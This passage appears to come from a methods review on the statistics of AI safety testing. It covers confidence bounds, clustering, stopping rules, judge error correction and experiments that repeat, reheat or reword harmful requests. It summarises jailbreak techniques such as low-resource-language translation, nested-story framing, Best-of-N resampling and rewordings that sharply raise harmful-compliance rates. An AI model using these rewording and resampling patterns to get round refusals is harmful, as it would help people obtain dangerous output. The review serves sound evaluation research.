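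### Error bars for small tests

The usual error bar for a proportion comes from the normal approximation. With an observed rate r in n trials, it is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

If r is zero, the width is zero too, which would imply that 20 prompts without a failure prove the model never fails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on smaller ones by simulating models with known accuracy. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval both came close to their nominal level.

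In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran further simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items. The paper likewise recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data and warns against the bootstrap. It also cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

For claims about rare failures, the extra width of Clopper–Pearson intervals over Wilson intervals is useful because it keeps the error rate within 5% at every true failure rate. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 trials without a failure, while Clopper–Pearson requires 299. But a model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts passes 268 trials without a failure 6.8% of the time, so the Wilson bound's error rate exceeds 5%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but they drew their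 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, and an average over that range doesn't show how the intervals perform when failures are rare.

### Several responses to each prompt

All these intervals assume that trials are independent. Testers often draw several responses to each prompt, and these are not independent because the difficulty of the prompt affects all of them. Drawing ten responses to one prompt gives good evidence of how often the model fails on that prompt, but only weak evidence about other prompts.

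The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much responses to the same prompt have in common. If f(x) is the failure probability of prompt x and F is the population failure rate, then

ρ = Var[f(x)] / (F(1 − F)).

The model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has ρ = 0. The model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others has ρ = 1. With K responses to each prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect,

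1 + (K − 1)ρ,

a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally precise.

With 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 1,000 responses are therefore equivalent to about 156 independent ones, and a correct interval is about 2.5 times as wide as one that ignores the clustering. Collecting more responses per prompt adds little, because each prompt can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or about 1.67, independent responses, which limits the total for these 100 prompts to 167. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where models rated the same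 item repeatedly, this limit ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 independent ratings per item, and on one benchmark ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Correlations of 0.6 or higher between runs on the same problem do occur in practice. In Zhou, Wen and colleagues' *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), 16 models tried 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompt templates. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Unlimited repetition would have made the intervals at most 23% narrower than a single run would. These runs used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably lower the correlation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name individual people, reports a correlation of only 0.258, but with 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses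 still carried only as much information as 407 independent ones.

How much clustering matters depends on the claim. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval that pools all runs was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the average over the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the set of problems is fixed and sampling them adds no uncertainty.

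When a test finds no failures, ρ cannot be estimated at all, since every response has the same label. A tester could borrow a value from another study, but nothing in the data would reveal a bad choice. The safe treatment is to count prompts. If none of 100 randomly drawn prompts produced a failure in 10 responses, the bound on the share of prompts that would produce at least one is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. The population failure rate can't be higher than that share, so the bound covers it too, whatever ρ is. Three tests with 1,000 clean responses each then support very different claims:

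| Test | Bound on the average rate over the prompts tested | Bound on the population failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 0.3% | 2.95% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 responses | 0.3% | 95% |

None of these tests shows that a prompt cannot fail. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that a model may still have a small chance of solving each problem it has never solved, so the upper bound on the share of solvable problems stays close to 100%.

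If some responses fail, Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt and computing the error bar from those averages. Prompts can also form clusters, for instance when a tester writes 25 variants of one template. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, which leaves an effective sample of about 130 and widens an error bar of ±1.2 points to ±7.5. After a run with no failures on such a set, the tester should count each template or rule as one trial. Kaur likewise counts an expert's whole attack campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

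### Stopping when the result looks good

The guarantee also assumes that the results don't affect the number of trials. Suppose a tester wants to show a failure rate below 1% and runs 299 trials. If any fail, the tester extends the run to 473 trials and accepts one failure, then to 628 and accepts two, then to 773 and accepts three. If the model's true rate is exactly 1%, each test alone would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. Together, the four tests would pass it about 11% of the time, and a tester who could keep extending the run forever would be certain to pass it eventually.

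*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop evaluations early because every query costs money. Running out of budget does no harm if it would have happened at the same point whatever the results. Stopping because of the results requires a different method. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously.

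One way to build them is to bet, an idea that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, explains as a wager in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. To test the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%, start with a stake of 1. After each clean response multiply it by 0.998/0.99, and after each failure by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. At a true rate of 1% the expected multiplier is

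0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

and at higher rates it is less than 1. The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If it does reach 20, the tester can stop and claim a rate below 1%.

A run with no failures brings the stake to 20 after 373 responses, compared with 299 for the fixed test, and each failure adds about 200 more. The extra responses are needed because the tester may look at the result after every response. (Multiplying the stake by 1/0.99 after each pass and by 0 after a failure would take only 299 responses, but the first failure would reduce the stake to zero, so this is the ordinary zero-failure test.) To obtain a confidence sequence, the tester runs such a game against every candidate rate and keeps the rates for which the stake has not reached 20. If there are several responses per prompt, each bet must cover all the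 responses to one prompt.

Hsu and Shekhar also tried to reach a narrow interval sooner by using older models' results to choose informative questions. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better.

### Many claims, and claims chosen afterwards

A developer who tests 20 categories of harm at 95% confidence takes a 5% risk of a false claim in each. If the true rate in every category is at the tolerated limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

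*Automated Testing of Stochastic Systems* (Ševčíková, Borning and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of this problem in UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow that makes random choices. The developers had real traffic lights in their laboratory that turned red when an automatic test failed. The more tests they added, the more often the lights turned red by chance. The developers kept loosening the tests until they wondered whether they were hiding real errors, and then turned to formal hypothesis tests.

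The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With 20 claims, each is allowed an error of 0.25%, and supporting "below 1%" then takes 597 clean draws per category, about twice as many as before. Holm's method gives the same protection and never supports fewer claims. It ranks the claims by p-value, which here is the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true failure rate were at the limit. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives weaker protection, limiting the expected share of false claims among those the tester accepts. That may be enough for a first screening, but hardly for a release decision.

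Developers need no correction if they make a single claim, that all 20 rates are below 1%, and make it only when all 20 tests pass. If that claim is false, at least one category has a rate of 1% or more, and that category's test passes at most 5% of the time. Developers need the correction if they want to report whichever categories passed.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every test that somebody ran, whether or not the report mentions it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores. Question-by-question results would allow a more sensitive test, which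 might find significant differences between some of these pairs.

A tester who chooses a claim after looking at the data has implicitly made many unrecorded comparisons. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in each of 50 topics, and a tester draws 60 prompts per topic. The chance that at least one topic shows three or more failures, an observed rate of 5% or higher, is about two thirds. A tester who notices that topic and computes an interval for it alone would conclude that the model is worse there, even though its true failure rate is the same in every topic.

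After exploring the first sample freely, the tester should write down one claim and test it on new random draws. A failure condition found through a search needs the same test. Kaur recommends that laboratories register the harm categories, the sampling method and the decision rule before they test. Registration protects readers from claims adjusted to fit the results, though the laboratory still has to keep to its plan.

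### Bayesian statements

A regulator who asks how probable it is that a model's failure rate is below 1% wants something that a confidence bound does not provide. Bayesian methods do provide it, but they need a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, n clean trials give a 95% probability that the rate is below

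1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

For n = 300 this is 0.990%, almost the same as the confidence bound of 0.994%. The agreement depends on the prior. An optimistic developer might choose a prior with an average rate of 1 in 1,000, such as Beta(1, 999). This prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.30% before the first trial, and 300 clean trials lower that bound only to 0.23%, so most of the assurance comes from the developer's opinion. A Bayesian report should therefore show the result under several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept.

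A developer can use the probabilities of different failure rates directly in a decision. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails on 1% of prompts with the hypothesis that it fails on 0.5%. Testing 520 prompts without a failure divides the odds on the higher rate by nearly 14, and one failure in 520 still favours the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure divide the odds by only 1.3. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer should release only if the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure for the first pair of rates and 9,204 for the second.

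Bayesian models also work well on clustered data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured this model, because the simulated data were drawn from its prior. With mismatched priors, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

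Many Bayesians also hold that a tester may stop whenever they like, because the stopping rule doesn't change how probable the data are under each hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, keep their error guarantees under such stopping only if the prior and the hypotheses meet certain conditions. The stake in the betting test above is a Bayes factor, because it is the probability of the observed results at a failure rate of 0.2% divided by their probability at 1%. It meets those conditions, so the 5% limit holds no matter when the tester stops.

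## How errors in judging responses change the claim

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. A test measures the flag rate, the share of responses that the judge labels as failures. The flag rate differs from the failure rate unless the judge's false alarms and misses cancel out, and collecting more responses does not remove this difference.

### Keyword rules, model judges and people

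A list of phrases is free to use as a judge and always gives the same result for the same reply. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, counts a reply to a harmful request as a failure if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. But such a rule misses refusals in unusual words, and it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared judges with human consensus on 200 responses and found that a keyword list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

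A reply can also contain neither a refusal nor any help. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three open models. A keyword list counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a language model with written scoring instructions 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses selected from one of the tested models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier did not always count more successes than the scoring model. For an attack that hides requests inside nested science-fiction stories, it counted none in 150 cases, while the scoring model counted 56.

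The scoring instructions come from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. The judge decides whether a response is a refusal and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. Refusals score 0, and the published score for other responses is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as failures. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so it is a failure under their rule but not under the 0.75 cut-off that Angell and colleagues used with a related judge.

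*SARSteer* (2025) compares a model judge's verdicts with human labels for models that accept audio, *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) does so for models that accept images, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) does so for text models. In the rows for *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a failure.

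| Judge | Good responses flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 41 of 94 (44%) | 4 of 106 (4%) |
| Trained classifier, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 7 of 94 (7%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |
| Model judge, *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| Model judge, *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 12 of 135 (9%) | 19 of 240 (8%) |
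| Model judge, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge apparently reacted to the topic. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but as a share of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that only about 75 of them were safe, and the judge flagged ten of those, or about 13%.

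Human labels vary too. The two safety experts in that paper had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a model judge agreed closely with two reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused (kappa 0.89 and 0.93), but much less on whether it was harmful (0.56 and 0.50), because the judge labeled responses harmful too often. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are weaker at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance than explicit harms such as violence.

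*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. People labelled 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of which had been disguised by an attack. A StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every response as harmful, but people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right little more than half the time. That subset is unusually hard because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge recognises. Still, adding judges may not help, because on some kinds of request these judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The human labels also follow a definition that counts any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the model's instructions would never work.

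### When failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100,000 responses. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses will flag about 109 responses. Only 9 of those are failures, so the flag rate is about eleven times the failure rate.

This judge is far more accurate than any in the table, although false alarms may be less common in everyday conversations than in replies to harmful requests. The judge in the split-image paper flagged 233 responses, and people found 240 failures in the same set. The totals were close because 64% of the responses were failures, and at that rate the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. If only 10 of 100,000 responses were failures, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 8,900.

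False alarms can also make a zero-failure test very hard to pass. Model M must complete 3,000 draws without a flag to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses, even a flawless model has only a 5% chance of doing so. Misses make the test easier to pass, so passing it is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Since false alarms can only add flags, the failure rate is at most the flag rate divided by the share of failures the judge catches. If the judge catches 90% of failures, 3,000 draws without a flag support only an upper limit of about 1 in 900.

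Testers who look for the worst of many responses give the judge more chances to err. If they draw 1,000 responses to a perfectly safe prompt, a judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the paper multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

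### Correcting the rate

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, and w its false-positive rate, the share of good responses it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is F, the expected flag rate is

q = sF + w(1 − F),

and solving for F gives

F = (q − w) / (s − w).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates. In the example, q is 0.10899%, so F = 0.00899% / 89.9% = 0.01%, the true failure rate.

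But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If w is really 0.10% but the tester believes it is 0.09%, the corrected rate is 21 in 100,000, twice the true rate. If the tester believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring w to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 human-labelled good responses, nearly four times the number of responses in the test. Even if the tester knew w exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give a 95% interval of roughly −13 to 33 failures per 100,000.

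Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n responses in the test, and m₀ good responses and m₁ failures with human labels, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − F)² w(1 − w)/m₀ + F² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − w)².

When F is tiny, uncertainty about w counts almost in full and uncertainty about s hardly counts, so most of the human labels should go to good responses. If the judge is poor, the denominator s − w is small and magnifies any error in the numerator. For example, when s − w = 0.1, the error grows tenfold.

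*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to test whether a failure rate is below a limit α. The test compares the flag rate with w + (s − w)α, and lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about s and w. For model M and the judge in the example, the unadjusted threshold is 0.19%. Even a tester who knows s and w exactly needs about 12,500 draws to give a model that never fails an 80% chance of passing.

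If the tester has to estimate s and w, the judge may not be worth using. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when it gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a model that fails on 1 in 2,000 and a judge that catches 90% of failures, the condition requires a false-positive rate below about 0.02%. (They warn that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures.)

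A simpler remedy is for people to check every flagged response. In the example, they read 109 responses and confirm 9 failures, and dividing by s = 0.9 gives the correct estimate of 10. The 95% interval is now about 5 to 19 per 100,000. This method still requires a value for s, and a random sample contains too few failures to measure it. Testers can provoke more failures, but a judge may recognise those more easily than accidental ones.

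Error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of good and bad responses changes, if s and w stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption on exam questions. On biology answers, one judge had s − w = 0.09 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' results with one model's error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Freezing the judge, as OpenAI does with the graders in its forecasts, does not remove this problem, because the same judge can make different mistakes on a new model's responses.

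### Certificates for judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound a judge's error without setting aside labelled data for a separate test. PAC-Bayes theorems bound a trained model's error on new data by its training error plus a penalty for complexity. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing safety judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, and train only a very small adjustment to it, which they then compress. In one configuration, the whole adjustment takes 80 bits.

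A short description leaves little room for luck. There are only 2^80 adjustments of 80 bits, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large set of labels well by accident. A simpler and looser bound of the same kind adds

√[(80 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)]

to the error on n labelled responses, at 95% confidence. That is 15 percentage points for 1,344 responses and one point for 300,000. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled prompts and responses, Lamb and colleagues certify error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. The standard fine-tuning method they tested needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and its bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

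The certificate assumes that the model under test, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the prompt distribution all stay fixed. A change to any of them that alters the distribution of responses requires a new certificate. The certificate bounds the judge's total error but doesn't separately limit false positives. Since the flag rate and the failure rate can't differ by more than the judge's total error, a 16.9% certificate places the true failure rate within 16.9 percentage points of the flag rate, which is too wide a range to support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000". When 10 responses in 100,000 are failures, a judge that never flags anything misses every failure but has an error rate of only 0.01%.

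### Rules with more than one reading

Sensitivity and false-positive rates are defined only if every response has a correct label. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies instructions that don't settle which label is correct. In its example, a judge has to label comments as toxic or safe. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count, and safe if only literal insults do.

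Let D be the share of comments on which the two readings disagree. The judge receives the same instruction whichever reading the instruction's author intended, so its labels contain no information about which reading is right. On each disputed comment, the final label can match only one reading. The error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least D, and the larger is at least D/2. These bounds hold however many labels the judge produces, because more labels would only show more precisely how it applies the instruction, not what the author meant.

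Anahtarci estimates D from the judge model's own probabilities, counting a comment as ambiguous if both labels have a probability of at least 20%. For Qwen 2.5 3B and one moderation prompt, 29 of 100 comments were ambiguous. Subtracting 12.2 percentage points for sampling error and halving the result gives a certified minimum error of 8.4%. Two control tasks with exact rules gave zero, but so did a paraphrase of the moderation prompt, because the model then put nearly all its probability on one label. The estimate can therefore miss ambiguity in a rule when the judge is confident. The 8.4% also applies only to labels that are plausible under this model's probabilities. When Anahtarci wrote out two explicit readings, the resulting labels didn't match those plausible labels closely enough for the certified minimum to cover them.

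Longer instructions help if they settle the disputed cases. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) replaces a general question about harm with a separate rubric for each prompt. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's detailed rubric for political bias relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which mean different things in different political traditions. Rates also can't be compared across a change of rubric, because the same judge then measures something else, as *PReMISE* (2026) notes.

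Sometimes people disagree on principle about whether a response is a failure, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that allowing for several correct ratings can change which judge a tester selects and what the test concludes. In such cases the tester can report a failure rate for each reading of the rule. Rule R for model M counts a response as a failure if it "discourages the person from seeking help". Clinicians might disagree about whether this includes advice to wait a week and see. If 0.05% of responses are clear failures and another 2% give that advice, the failure rate is 0.05% on the narrow reading, which excludes the advice, and 2.05% on the broad one. The claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 is then true only on the narrow reading.

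## Experiments that repeat and reword the same prompt

One response to one wording of a request shows little about how a model handles that request. Several recent experiments therefore keep the request the same and vary the number of attempts, the temperature or the wording.

### Ten thousand attempts at one request

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no attack added, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they recorded one greedy response and then 10,000 responses at temperature 1.

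| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models depends on the number of responses per request. Up to about 1,000 responses, Llama 3.1 8B had failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, and after that it had failed on more. This can happen if fewer requests have a moderate failure probability for Llama than for Qwen, but more have a very small one.

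The last column counts every request that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't measure typical risk. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and it then counts as much as a request that the model always grants. By itself, the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B could mean an average failure rate as low as 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced a single harmful response, or as high as 74%, if they produced one on every attempt. The figure also grows with the number of attempts, so it can't be interpreted without that number.

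False alarms could account for some of the 74%. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.3 in 10,000 safe responses, that alone could produce the whole figure. The Olmo result is some reassurance, because if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have pushed Olmo above 17.9%. But a judge can err more often on one model's responses than on another's, as Fiedler found with exam answers.

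The experiment is most relevant to someone who can automate thousands of attempts, and to services where many people send the same request. Some requests need far fewer attempts. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses, and for these the median expected number of attempts needed was two. That median is low partly because each combination was tried only 20 times, so a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would rarely have been included.

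Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matches the majority label of five responses only 90.3% of the time. The majority label is the wrong measure for rare failures, because it counts a request as refused even if the model refuses it three times and grants it twice.

Repeating prompts raises the share that fail at least once, but it doesn't change the expected failure rate. The distinction matters for *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), whose method comes from engineers who heat and shake electronic parts to find defects sooner. Broadwater sent 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to four models. The conventional test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The stress test used 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

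Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on the conventional test. In the stress test at temperature 0, they failed on 19.5% and 7.8% of responses. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can understate operational risk. But the expected average score is the same for three responses as for 100. The stress-test labels convert to 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS under the study's scoring rule, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.03 between the two tests. The tests probably differed in something besides the number of responses, perhaps the marking.

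The comparison of the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater's broad definition includes gibberish and any reply that avoids a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under that definition, 11 times as often if gibberish is excluded, and 4 times as often if only harmful content counts.

### Whether a low temperature removes failures

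Lowering the temperature makes a harmful response rarer only if the model is more likely to refuse. If the odds in the earlier example are reversed, a prompt that fails 98% of the time at temperature 1 fails 99.96% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always fails under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower the average failure rate over many prompts.

An experiment that uses only prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding can detect changes only in the harmful direction, from refusing to answering. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, selected such prompts for seven open models and drew ten responses to each at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, between 15% and 38% did. Not all of these responses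 were harmful, since the models also refuse some harmless prompts.

Howard and colleagues use the greedy response as a safeguard. Their software first generates a few tokens greedily. If these match the opening of a typical refusal, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples as usual. At temperature 2, this reduced the range from 15–38% to 2–12%. The safeguard adds no protection for harmful requests that the model grants under greedy decoding.

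Studies that average over all prompts find smaller and less consistent effects. One of them, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), varied the temperature for one version of Olmo 3 7B. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 problems in arithmetic and variable tracking, where a failure is a wrong answer.

| Source and model | Failure | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
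|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwater, Gemma 3N E4B (pilot study) | Not safe and coherent | 5.5% at T = 0 | 7.6% at T = 1 |
| Broadwater, GPT-OSS 20B | Not safe and coherent | about 8% at T = 0 | about 3% at T = 0.8 |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answer to an AILuminate prompt | 5.2–6.4% up to T = 1 | 14.1% at T = 1.3 |
| Grover, Mixtral 8x7B | Wrong answer | 69.6% with greedy decoding | 69.7% at T = 1 |
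| Grover, OLMoE 7B | Wrong answer | 94.2% with greedy decoding | 96.2% at T = 1 |

Most of the five-point drop for GPT-OSS must come from less gibberish, because at temperature 0, 6.1% of its responses were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful or evasive. The other three models Broadwater tested hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8.

High temperatures can also make a model look safer by making its output incoherent. At temperature 1.6, Olmo no longer fulfilled any request on a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, because its output had degenerated. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suspects incoherent output there too. However, the labels were less stable at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.

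Small differences between temperatures may be noise. Two greedy runs of the same Olmo model on SORRY-Bench gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0%, and only 63% of the responses were identical. Across all settings from greedy decoding to temperature 1, unsafe rates ranged from 3.0% to 4.1%.

Some evidence favours low temperatures. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks from one benchmark succeeded much more often against two reasoning models with extra safety training when the temperature was above 0.8. *DeepGuard* (2026), which trains models to write secure code, reports that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised its combined score for security and correctness by 11.77%.

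No study in this group found that a low temperature removes failures. Even under greedy decoding, the five models Angell tested gave harmful responses to between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests, and the best model Grover tested got seven problems in ten wrong. With greedy decoding on a deterministic system, a given prompt fails either every time or never. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that an attack found under these conditions works every time. They also argue that deterministic tests underestimate rare failures, but this is true only for products that sample at a positive temperature.

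### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok 3 to reword each request in 25 ways that different users might plausibly type. Grok refused to reword four requests about biosecurity, which left 309. They estimated the failure probability of every version with importance sampling, a rare-event method that needs far fewer responses than counting failures directly.

The rewrites often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated failure probability of 5 × 10^-12. A rewrite with the words "belittle someone" had an estimate of 1.5 × 10^-3, 300 million times higher. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewrite raised the estimate from 1.3 × 10^-7 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2 × 10^-4 to 0.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

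The exact ratios are not very reliable. Nobody can confirm a probability of 5 × 10^-12 by counting, since that would take about 600 billion responses without a failure. The comparison is also between one original and the worst of 25 rewrites, which would usually have a higher failure probability even if the original were typical. Some rewrites change the meaning too. One original asks how to beat up a neighbour without leaving evidence, while its rewrite asks only how to confront the neighbour physically and avoid detection.

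A simpler check supports the main finding. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These shares come from counting responses directly, so errors in the importance sampling can't explain the increase.

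Other experiments found much weaker effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced the word in each harmful prompt that did most to trigger a refusal. The small open models it tested refused less often, but the average harmfulness of their responses rose by at most 0.04.

In a five-day training project in 2026, a group new to the field reworded seven prompts in 26 ways, from typos to changes of tone. They scored 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Hardly any kind of rewording consistently raised or lowered the scores across models and tests. The clearest exception was framing the prompt as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy, mainly in less capable models.

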